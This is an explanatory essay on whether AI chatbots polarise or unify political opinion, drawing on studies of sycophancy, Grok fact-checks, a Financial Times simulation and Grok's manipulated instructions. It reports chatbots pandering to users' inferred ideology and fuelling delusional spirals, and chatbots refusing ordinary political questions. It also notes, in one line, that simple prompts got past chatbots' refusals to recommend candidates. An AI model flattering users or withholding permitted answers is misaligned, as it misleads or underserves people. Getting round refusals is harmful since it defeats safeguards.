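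This theory seems to describe media markets better than the technologies themselves. Cable turned television from a converging medium into a diverging one, though people still watched on the same sets. Radio changed in the opposite direction. The economist and blogger Noah Smith, in an essay that Asia Times republished, recalls Charles Coughlin, a 1930s radio host who called Hitler a hero, and argues that broadcasters later became staid and centrist because they had little competition. A critical blog post, *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), points out that early printing presses were expensive and soon came under state control, while amateurs were broadcasting by radio from the 1920s. If markets do matter more than technology, whether chatbots converge will depend partly on how many companies make them and whether those companies expect to profit from being different.

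People who watch the same newscasts can still move apart on policy, as Americans evidently did in the 1970s. The same post dates the rise in polarisation between Democrats and Republicans to that decade, and in the middle of it three-quarters of the televisions on at dinner time were still showing the networks.

### Why chatbots might resemble the networks

Matthews expects chatbots to bring people's senses of reality closer together, the opposite of what social media did. The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He argues that social media moved influence from experts and editors to the public, and that large language models (LLMs) are moving some of it back. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper quotes his summary that "LLMs are a technocratising force".

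Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann argued that the modern world was too vast for citizens to understand at first hand, so societies needed experts in these bureaus to assemble the facts and explain them. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams thinks commercial chatbots now do this job, though the companies that built them were seeking profit and did not plan this.

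This works only if different people get much the same answer. Matthews expects that they will, because the big models learn from very similar collections of text and behave in basically the same way for everyone until a user gives them some context. He thinks most people give very little. About half of ChatGPT use is asking for information, according to an internal OpenAI study he cites, and many people treat the chatbot as a better search engine. The few users who give a lot of context, such as programmers who have written pages of standing instructions, may get quite different answers.

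The second reason looks weaker than the first. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, one paragraph about the user was enough to increase unwarranted agreement, and a chatbot with a memory can collect that much without the user meaning to provide it. The user may not have to state a political view, since *AI Pandering* found that chatbots adjusted their answers to an ideology they inferred from the conversation.

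Chatbots trained on similar text can still reach different verdicts. Renault and colleagues (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied more than 1.5 million requests in which X users asked Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a claim. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 percent, one called the claim true and the other called it false. These posts were probably harder than average, because people seldom ask for a check on something obvious, but the chatbots still fell far short of giving users one shared account of the facts.

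The argument also depends on the common answer being a good one, and Williams and Smith disagree about what that answer will be. Williams expects answers that lean heavily towards expert opinion, partly because companies compete to build accurate systems. Smith expects something nearer to the average view of the whole country. He reasons that a Democrat on social media mostly hears from other Democrats, whereas a chatbot has learned from both Democrats and Republicans and will pull her towards the middle. When most of the public disagrees with the experts, a chatbot's answer can't match both. And if one party is closer to the experts, supporters of the other will find an expert answer partisan.

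The best evidence for Williams's version comes from the same fact-checking requests. In the later results reported in *Fact-check?* (2026), three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts. Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the professionals matched one another (59.3 percent). This is impressive for Grok, but it also shows how often experts disagree about what is true on X.

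Finally, people have to accept the answer. Williams thinks chatbots have advantages here that no human expert can match. In a passage that Smith quotes, Williams says they can answer a person's particular objections for as long as she likes "without them ever getting tired or frustrated". They are also polite, whereas experts who set out to educate the public can come across as condescending, and accepting a correction from one can feel like losing a contest. Chatbots offer the same information without threatening anyone's status.

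Private conversations have that advantage, but the Minneapolis thread was public. Someone who summons Grok into an argument on X often hopes to prove an opponent wrong in front of an audience, which can be humiliating for the opponent. *Fact-check?* notes that some users tag the chatbot just to mock whoever wrote the post. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbots' fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. Perplexity's fact-checks produced no such split.

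### How sure the optimists are

Matthews subtitles his essay "one cheer for LLMs" and calls his theory provisional. Sycophancy worries him most, because a user whose chatbot supports her delusions is having a very different experience from everyone else. He suspects that this happens to a minority of users, after they have given the chatbot a lot of context, and that the prospect of large payouts to people harmed this way is pushing companies to fix it. He adds that he doesn't know this, and that such delusional spirals may be more common than he thinks. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a long conversation with occasional flattery was enough to cause a spiral, so his argument depends on how many people have such conversations.

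Williams calls his own thesis "highly speculative". Hvylya reports that he admits his confidence comes mainly from using chatbots heavily and comparing their answers with what he reads elsewhere. He expects chatbots to shift opinion towards experts only "at the margin", and he accepts that experts are often wrong. Most people pay little attention to politics, and he thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably reduce right-wing populism far more than any change in the information they receive.

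### The *Financial Times* simulation

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to quantify the argument in an article published on 28 March 2026. His data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, as the linguistics blog Language Log noted in *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He used language models to simulate users, who discussed 61 of the survey's policy questions with Grok, GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. Some simulated users disclosed political views based on the survey answers and others did not, so he could test whether the chatbots shifted their answers towards the views users disclosed.

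Every chatbot moved its users away from the extremes. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly to the left but those on the far left to the right. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, which moved most people to the right and conservative hardliners back towards the middle. Hvylya reports that the pattern held after allowing for sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as the claims that vaccines cause autism and that elections are rigged. People who post on social media are more likely than the general population to believe these theories.

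None of the movement in this simulation is a measured change of mind. Burn-Murdoch calculated it, by assuming that a user's new position is 80 percent the old one and 20 percent the chatbot's reply:

new position = 0.8 × old position + 0.2 × reply

On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), one user might start at 9 and another at 1. If a chatbot gives both a centre-left reply at 4, and each moves a fifth of the way towards it, the first ends at 8 and the second at 1.6. The distance between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4.

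A chatbot that tailors its replies still brings these two users closer if each reply is milder than the user's own view. Suppose the user at 9 gets a reply at 7 and the user at 1 gets a reply at 3. Each reply takes the user's side, but the users end at 8.6 and 1.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.2.

| Reply to the user at 9 | Reply to the user at 1 | New positions | Distance |
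|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 and 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 8.6 and 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 and 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 9.2 and 0.8 | 8.4 |

The new distance between two users is 80 percent of the old distance plus 20 percent of the distance between the chatbot's replies to them. It can grow only if the replies are further apart than the users were. For two users near opposite ends of the scale, the replies would have to be more extreme than the users. So once chatbots were found to be milder than hardliners, this rule guaranteed that hardliners would converge.

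If people choose chatbots by party, the same rule that draws hardliners together pushes moderates slightly apart, because Grok and the other chatbots pull towards different points. Suppose Grok always replies with a 6 and ChatGPT with a 4. A mild conservative at 5.5 who uses Grok moves to 5.6, and a mild liberal at 4.5 who uses ChatGPT moves to 4.4, so the distance between them grows from 1 point to 1.2. Some sorting by party may already be happening on X, where *Fact-check?* reports that the users who asked Grok for fact-checks leaned Republican and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

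### Which criticisms survive

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist in Toronto, criticised the simulation in UnHerd (2026) a week after it appeared. His most damaging objection is to the 20 percent shift, which Burn-Murdoch justified by citing an experiment on persuasion in the journal *Science*. The chatbots in that experiment had instructions to change people's minds, and LSE, one of the universities involved, notes that researchers had trained some of them specifically to persuade. An ordinary chatbot answering a question about tax has no such instructions. Rosen-Birch adds that the experiment never supported applying the same 20 percent shift to everyone, and that many people are not open to persuasion on contentious subjects.

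This objection rules out any claim about the size of the effect. If the rule applied after every conversation, ten conversations with a chatbot that always replied with a 4 would reduce the 8-point distance to less than 1, which is hard to believe of real voters. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the 20 percent weight. With a weight of 2 percent, the users at 9 and 1 would still move closer, to a distance of 7.84. Burn-Murdoch could drop the borrowed figure and still claim that chatbots pull hardliners inwards, as long as people move at least slightly towards what they hear.

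Rosen-Birch also objects to the simulated users. Nobody has shown that one language model persuading another resembles a model persuading a person, and models tend to be agreeable and to seek consensus. This objection only partly applies to the simulation, because Burn-Murdoch says he never relied on the simulated users to change their minds. He averaged their opening opinions with the chatbots' replies. Real people may still write differently from the simulated ones. They may be angrier, or return to the same subject for weeks, and so draw different replies from the chatbot.

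His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy looks mistaken, since some of the simulated users disclosed their opinions and the chatbots still gave milder replies. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* objects more convincingly to the starting positions. Burn-Murdoch's charts put most Americans left of centre, with the largest group at the far left. After an exchange with him on the social network Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the data exaggerated the differences between the parties, so the position shown as far left was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, some of the users the chatbots "moderated" were ordinary Democrats. The blogger also asks why opinion stayed split into two camps if chatbots converge so strongly, and suspects sycophancy. The formula explains the split more simply, because a single reply with a weight of 20 percent can't merge two camps.

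Policy questions are also an odd way to test whether people will share the same facts. There is no objectively correct amount to spend on the police, for example, though Burn-Murdoch writes of chatbots pushing people towards "objective reality". The 61 questions are relevant to issue polarisation, but his finding on conspiracy theories, which comes from an audit of what chatbots say, is more directly relevant to shared facts.

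The averaging rule also assumes away the main fear about sycophancy. In the table, a chatbot that repeats each user's position back leaves both users where they were. Under averaging, Ana and Ben, who disagreed about the speed limit, would never move either, whereas under Bayes' rule they became nearly certain of opposite views when they trusted the chatbot. The two camps therefore disagree about how people respond when a chatbot agrees with them, and the simulation can't settle this because Burn-Murdoch built one answer into it. The convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann measured in real people fits the averaging rule, but it concerned initial leanings, not settled party loyalties.

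## The case that the effects will be small

Chatbots can divide people by flattering them or unite them by giving everyone the same facts, but both effects require people to discuss politics with them and take the answers seriously. Some researchers doubt that enough people will. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that commentators have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections in democracies. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes their understanding of politics. Nyhan also led the Facebook experiment on like-minded content, which detected no effect on attitudes.

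### Why changing many minds is hard

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, and most people pay little attention to politics. Content generators can write a thousand articles for almost nothing, but people have no more time to read them. Simon and Altay point out that the internet was already full of low-quality content that hardly anyone noticed. People who read false stories mostly seek them out because the stories fit what they already believe, and they could find plenty before generative AI.

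People also judge a message by its source. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more influence than a sharp one shared by an ordinary social media user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Generative AI can improve the user's video, but it can't give the user the BBC's reputation. Repeating a claim may not make it more convincing either. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, but this effect disappears when they distrust the source.

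Even messages that do reach people seldom change how they vote. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 election cycle in the United States. Yet a review of 40 field experiments, which Simon and Altay cite, estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, 1.7 million voters considered open to persuasion each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months. The experiment was large enough for the researchers to detect the advertisements' small effect on who turned out to vote.

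When people do change their minds, they usually move only a little and often move back. They also keep hearing from friends, relatives and the other side's campaign. Simon and Altay's main answer to the fear of sycophancy is that few people live in sealed echo chambers, so a flattering chatbot has to compete with everyone else they listen to, as it did with the honest reports Ben read about the speed limit.

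Simon and Altay also compare chatbots with spouses. People tend to choose partners who already share their politics, and there is little evidence that couples then persuade each other to agree. Simon and Altay see no reason to expect an AI companion to have much more influence than someone people love and live with. The comparison is less convincing for questions of fact, because many people ask chatbots about subjects such as vaccine trials, on which few would treat a spouse as an authority. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots have changed opinions in experiments, including belief in conspiracy theories, but note that the participants were paid to take part.

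These obstacles seem much more serious for content generators than for chatbots. A campaign advertisement interrupts people, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about immigration has already decided to pay attention and may also trust the chatbot. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20 percent of people worldwide trust news from chatbots, compared with 44 percent of chatbot users. Part of that difference must arise because people who distrust chatbots avoid them. But the people a chatbot could influence are its users, so their trust matters more than the public's. Simon and Altay themselves expect trust to grow as chatbots become more accurate.

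The case for small effects is also stronger for votes than for factual beliefs. Fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs, but they have little effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. And people can accept new facts very quickly when sources they trust agree, as they did when Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022. A chatbot could therefore correct or distort millions of people's beliefs about the unemployment rate without changing the result of an election.

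### How many people use chatbots, and for what

Chatbot use is now common in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, about half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter of all adults used them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of users as 49 percent, up from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. About four in ten adults used chatbots to search for information, one of the most common uses, but only 13 percent used them to get news.

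The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, found a similar gap in its 2026 survey, which covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Ten percent had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, but just 1 percent called chatbots their main source of news.

News includes sport, weather and celebrities, so these figures don't show how many people ask about politics. Several American polls from 2026 covered political use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults, conducted shortly before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC (2026), a research centre of the Associated Press and the polling organisation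 NORC. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May survey by the firm Change Research, weighted to represent registered voters. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* reports a March survey of 1,000 adults.

| What people told the pollster | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
| They were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
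| They had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% | Labow |
| They used chatbots at least sometimes to inform themselves about politics | about 44% | Verasight |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, mostly because the questions differ. Pew counted people who were already using chatbots for the elections, while AP-NORC also counted those who only planned to use AI. Verasight asked about politics in general and counted everyone who didn't answer "never", which could include someone who had used a chatbot once to check a claim. About 24 percent of its respondents used chatbots to check claims, and about 8 percent used them to gather material to win an argument.

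Simon and Altay's premise holds well for elections, where other sources remain far more popular than chatbots. In the Change Research survey, 68 percent of respondents expected to learn about candidates from news articles, 62 percent from friends, family or colleagues, and 53 percent from social media. The premise is less certain for politics as a whole.

The case for small effects is also weaker for AI answers that people don't seek out. Six in ten adults in Pew's February survey read the AI summaries that appear above search results, a larger share than use chatbots. Google withholds its summaries from some searches about breaking news, but the Reuters Institute found them in searches for background to the news. Someone looking up the history of a war may therefore read an AI's account of it without having chosen to.

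Heavy news consumers and people with strong political views are also more likely than most to get news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 18 percent of the heaviest news consumers did so, compared with 7 percent of those who get news once a day. The shares were 16 percent on the far left and 15 percent on the far right, perhaps because people with strong views follow the news more closely. This pattern suggests the effects will be small, because heavy news consumers have many other sources to check a chatbot's answer against, and strong partisans are presumably harder to persuade. But it also means that hardliners, whose views chatbots moderated in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, are more likely than most people to ask real chatbots about the news.

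### What an average shift conceals

The argument for small effects comes down to a multiplication:

average shift = share of voters exposed × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose a fifth of voters, close to AP-NORC's figure, have a conversation with a chatbot that moves them 4 points on a 100-point scale of support for a policy. If a third of that shift lasts until the election, the average voter has moved by 0.2 × 4 × 1/3, or about 0.27 points. Using Pew's 8 percent instead of a fifth gives 0.11. The 4 points and the third are assumptions, but the average shift would be large only if they were far too low. A shift of 0.27 points is less than a tenth of the margin of error in the AP-NORC poll.

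But a small average shift can hide polarisation. Suppose half of the people exposed are Greens and half are Blues, and the chatbot moves Greens up the scale and Blues down by the same amount. Each party's average moves 0.27 points away from the other's, so the gap between them grows by 0.53 points, yet the average shift across all voters is zero. It would also be zero if the chatbot had drawn the two parties together by the same amount.

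Simon and Altay describe a case in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. They offer this as evidence that repetition has limits, but it is also evidence that one message can push two parties apart. They argue elsewhere that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters in 2024, there would have been visible traces, such as odd discrepancies in the polls. But opposite shifts that cancelled out would not show up in the poll totals.

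A small shift can also decide a close election if it is all in one direction. Suppose the 4 points are a rise in each exposed person's chance of voting for one of two candidates. That candidate's vote share rises by 0.27 percentage points and the rival's falls by as much, so the margin changes by 0.53 points, or about 53,000 votes in an election with 10 million voters. The effects of chatbots with opposite slants would partly cancel out, but those of one widely used model with a consistent slant would not.

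Repeated use could matter more than either. If the same fifth of voters had one such conversation a month for a year, and the lasting effects added up, each user would move 16 points and the average voter 3.2. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, perhaps because the chatbot was repeating itself, users would move only 2.7 points and the average voter 0.53. The experiment with 754 advertisements suggests repetition adds little. However, those voters had no particular reason to trust the advertisers, and many chatbot users trust their chatbot. Someone who returns every week can also raise objections the last conversation left unanswered.

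An average of 0.27 points could also mean that one voter in a hundred moved 27 points permanently and nobody else moved. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters in the midterms asked AI to research their ballot and even to choose a candidate for them. The chatbot's suggestion could decide their vote in a local race they know nothing else about. Of Verasight's respondents, 63 percent were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, but 11 percent were very comfortable with it.

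### Whether past elections are a guide

Critics of the small-effects view object that evidence about earlier elections and weaker models can't show what better, more widely used models will do. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that generative AI did not cause the widespread disaster some feared in 2024, but they warn against mistaking that success for stability. AI use is growing quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 percent in April 2025 to 38 percent that November, while the share using it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion.

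Sceptics reply that the main limits are human. A better model doesn't give people more time for politics, make them care about it or stop their friends from influencing them. Simon was already sceptical of large effects in 2023, before the elections that others expected AI to disrupt. The 2026 midterms have so far been consistent with that view. Half of American adults were using chatbots by then, but Van Green found that few used them for the elections. Kotran quotes Harvard's Ash Center, which by late October knew of no standout case of deepfakes misleading a group of voters.

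Growth in political use may also be slower than growth in general use. In Pew's February survey, about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. The trade magazine Press Gazette reports from the Reuters Institute's data that weekly use for news was rising worldwide but not in Britain or the United States. The worldwide share will take more than three years to double from 10 percent if it gains three points every year, or about two years if it keeps growing by the same proportion.

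This reply is more convincing about exposure than about persuasion. A model that gives better evidence and answers objections more precisely could change minds more, and for longer, even if people still spend only a few minutes with it. Because the calculation multiplies its factors, doubling both exposure and the shift per conversation would raise the average from 0.27 points to 1.07. Most voters would still not change their position, but few politicians would call an effect of that size negligible.

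Both papers also allow that the effects could be larger in some cases. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* points to groups with few resources, which can use AI to produce content and monitor others more easily, and to governments that control the development of AI and could build their preferred narratives into it. Simon and Altay confine their argument to broadly democratic countries. Their case depends on people having other trusted sources to compare with a chatbot's answer, and a government that controls the chatbots may control those sources too.

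## The case that common answers are themselves the danger

If chatbots drew people towards the same view of the world, a handful of companies would supply that view. Critics consider this dangerous even if it leaves people less hostile to one another. The shared view may be wrong, and people who notice the mistake may be ignored. Whoever controls a widely used chatbot can also change its answers for millions of people at once, as Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has done several times with Grok.

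### Being wrong together

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to market prices, election results and official statistics. All of these compress what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to use. The compression discards detail, and someone who sees only the result can't tell what is missing. Before 2008, for example, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few main variables. The economy looked stable by those measures, and central banks largely ignored the trouble building up in the housing market until it caused a global crisis.

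Language models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare or new. Farrell and colleagues therefore think the models might make culture more uniform. They don't think this is inevitable, and suggest that developers could instead have different models debate one another and look for gaps in what experts know.

Answers that follow expert opinion also repeat the experts' mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that the new coronavirus was not airborne. Specialists in airborne particles disagreed, and in 2021 the organisation accepted that the virus could spread through the air. A chatbot that followed official advice in 2020 would have given the wrong answer to everyone who asked.

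Suppose five sources each get one question in ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will be wrong on the same question less than 1 percent of the time, and all five will be wrong on only one question in 100,000. Someone who compares them will almost always find at least one right answer. But if all five took their answers from the same chatbot, they will all be wrong on the same one question in ten, and comparing them won't expose the mistake. Today's chatbots are not that uniform, as the disagreements between Grok's and Perplexity's fact-checks show.

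Dissenters could also lose their audience without being censored. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) point out in *AI as Social Technology* that a chatbot's answer connects its user to the people who wrote the training text, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. If one of those people is a scientist who disagrees with her colleagues, the chatbot may reduce her argument to a brief caveat, and the user may never learn her name.

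Agreement that comes from a chatbot may also be weaker than agreement people reach by arguing. In his book *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson describes how American doctors, patients and donors' families spent a decade disputing a formula for allocating donor kidneys. Not everyone liked the result, but most could accept it. A chatbot could suggest a reasonable formula in a minute, but the people affected would not have negotiated it with one another.

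### How a company can steer the answers

A company can steer a chatbot through its training text, preference training, the instructions it adds to each conversation and the sources the chatbot searches.

The training text is the hardest of these to inspect from outside. In June 2025 Musk asked X users to post "divisive facts" for training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included the false claims that second-hand smoke doesn't exist and that covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

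Preference training and similar training on chosen examples can give a chatbot a consistent slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes two political quizzes that its researchers gave seven chatbots in 2025. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to nearly every question. It rated Democrats at 20 and Republicans at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas nearly all the others rated both at 50 or refused to answer. But when the researchers repeated their questions, Arya's answers varied on 42.5 percent of them, and it sometimes jumbled the letters of a reply.

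Instructions are much quicker to change. A company can put text before the user's message, usually without showing it to the user, and rewrite that text overnight. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people".

In February 2025 Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague and said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In both cases, by the company's account, one person had been able to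 change the answers everyone received.

The next changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. In its account, the answer then became low fertility rates, a particular concern of his. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, as Fortune (2025) also reported. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes another new instruction, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

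On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day and paused Grok's replies. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI later traced the problem to an update made the night before the remarks and removed outdated code. Experts interviewed by Czopek put more weight on the new instructions and on Grok's training on X posts. Whatever the cause, xAI had clearly not predicted the result.

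To isolate the effect of the instructions, *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under several sets of instructions that xAI had used over time, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. FlowingData (2025) quotes the main result, that by 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The instructions therefore seem to have caused most of the slant, though they were an imprecise way to produce it.

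A company can also influence an answer by choosing what the chatbot reads before replying. In July 2025 users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts when they asked about politics. xAI appears to have stopped this by changing the chatbot's instructions, according to *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*.

Sources may also explain part of a result from October 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok and OpenAI's GPT to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97 percent. The pattern mostly held against local opinion, with Grok choosing the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts and GPT the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily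 Republican ones.

A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers, and X appeared in 41 percent. Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). This suggests that its searches influenced its answers, but a chatbot that already leans one way may also search for material that fits its leaning. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's social network Truth Social, shows that sources don't always determine the answer. It cited the same few conservative outlets in every reply, yet its quiz answers placed it on the left.

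OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a connection meant for software developers, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. Grok's consumer app also declined. But Parikh said simple prompts got around these refusals and produced much the same recommendations (Syzov, 2026, on the Ukrainian site InternetUA).

People discovered the 2025 changes to Grok quickly, partly because Grok replies in public on X and its behaviour was so strange. xAI has also published Grok's instructions since May 2025, although Begeek reports that Convovo's researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some requests. A subtle change to a private chatbot would be much harder to find. If it affected one political question in fifty, a random set of 41 questions would miss it 44 percent of the time.

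### An encyclopedia with one author

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and the company presented its own version as more neutral.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A text-classifying program estimated whether the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals, which gave every biography a score for its lean. Among the 1,022 politicians who had voting records in Congress, Grokipedia's biographies differed from Wikipedia's roughly as follows:

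shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

Voting scores run from about −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. The biography of a conservative at 0.5 shifts 0.18 to the right, while that of a liberal at −0.5 shifts 0.05 to the left. The biography of a Democrat at about −0.3 doesn't shift at all. So the average Democratic biography could stay in place even though Grokipedia moved those of the most liberal Democrats further left.

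Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk had supported. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where his political group spent money had shifted by about as much as those of 31 Republicans in similar races where it didn't. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. In that case Grokipedia would exaggerate political divisions without anyone having planned it. But the program used to measure the shift doesn't distinguish between sentences that take a politician's side and sentences that only describe the politician's position, so some of the shift may be description.

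*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models, including Grok, to judge articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's, and Grok itself rated Grokipedia slightly worse. The ranking is more informative than the percentages because the models differed widely in how many articles they classed as neutral, from 25 percent for Claude to 86.9 percent for DeepSeek. The models also found that Wikipedia favoured socially liberal politicians, which gives Musk's complaint some support, and that Grokipedia favoured politicians on the economic right.

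Grokipedia's influence is still small. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives one count in which AI systems cited Grokipedia 356,200 times and Wikipedia 24.9 million times. Grokipedia stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026, and almost nobody noticed, according to Masnick and Moody of the blog Techdirt. Updates had resumed by late September, Monakhova reports on the Russian business site RB.RU. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Adair credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details despite its errors.

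### Government pressure

In China the state limits what chatbots can say. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the government. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. That September, a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, but anyone can easily reproduce DeepSeek's refusals.

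These limits can spread beyond China because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and build on. Publication also makes the limits easier to remove. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Users can't retrain a model in this way if its owner keeps it private.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. The order treats concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. The order doesn't cover the models companies offer the public, but a company may prefer not to maintain a separate version for the government.

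So far the order has had little visible effect on the political slant of mainstream chatbots. When Brookings tested them in the autumn of 2025, only Grok had moved clearly to the right, and one of the two quizzes still classed it as an "establishment liberal". That was only a few months after the order, but GPT still chose Democrats in Convovo's test a year later. The administration doesn't seem satisfied either. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into their answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Musk is the one who has been caught doing this.

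Pressure could instead make chatbots answer fewer political questions. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused far more of the quiz questions than the previous version, and Gemini refused them all. Brookings doesn't attribute this to the order. But refusing is an easy way to avoid accusations of bias, and if every company adopts it, people will have to look elsewhere for answers to political questions.

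### What companies earn by being accurate or agreeable

Dan Williams expects chatbots to spread expert opinion, partly because of commercial competition. A bank or hospital that pays for a chatbot loses money when the answers are wrong, so AI companies have a reason to make them accurate. xAI offered businesses a more neutral version of Grok and released a politically slanted one to the public on X, which fits this argument well.

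The same example also suggests that money from businesses doesn't guarantee accurate answers for the public. People seldom find out that a political answer was wrong, and Brookings cites research showing that they tend to prefer models that share their beliefs, so a company that competes for their time may profit from agreeing with them. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 shows how a model can become too agreeable without anyone intending it.

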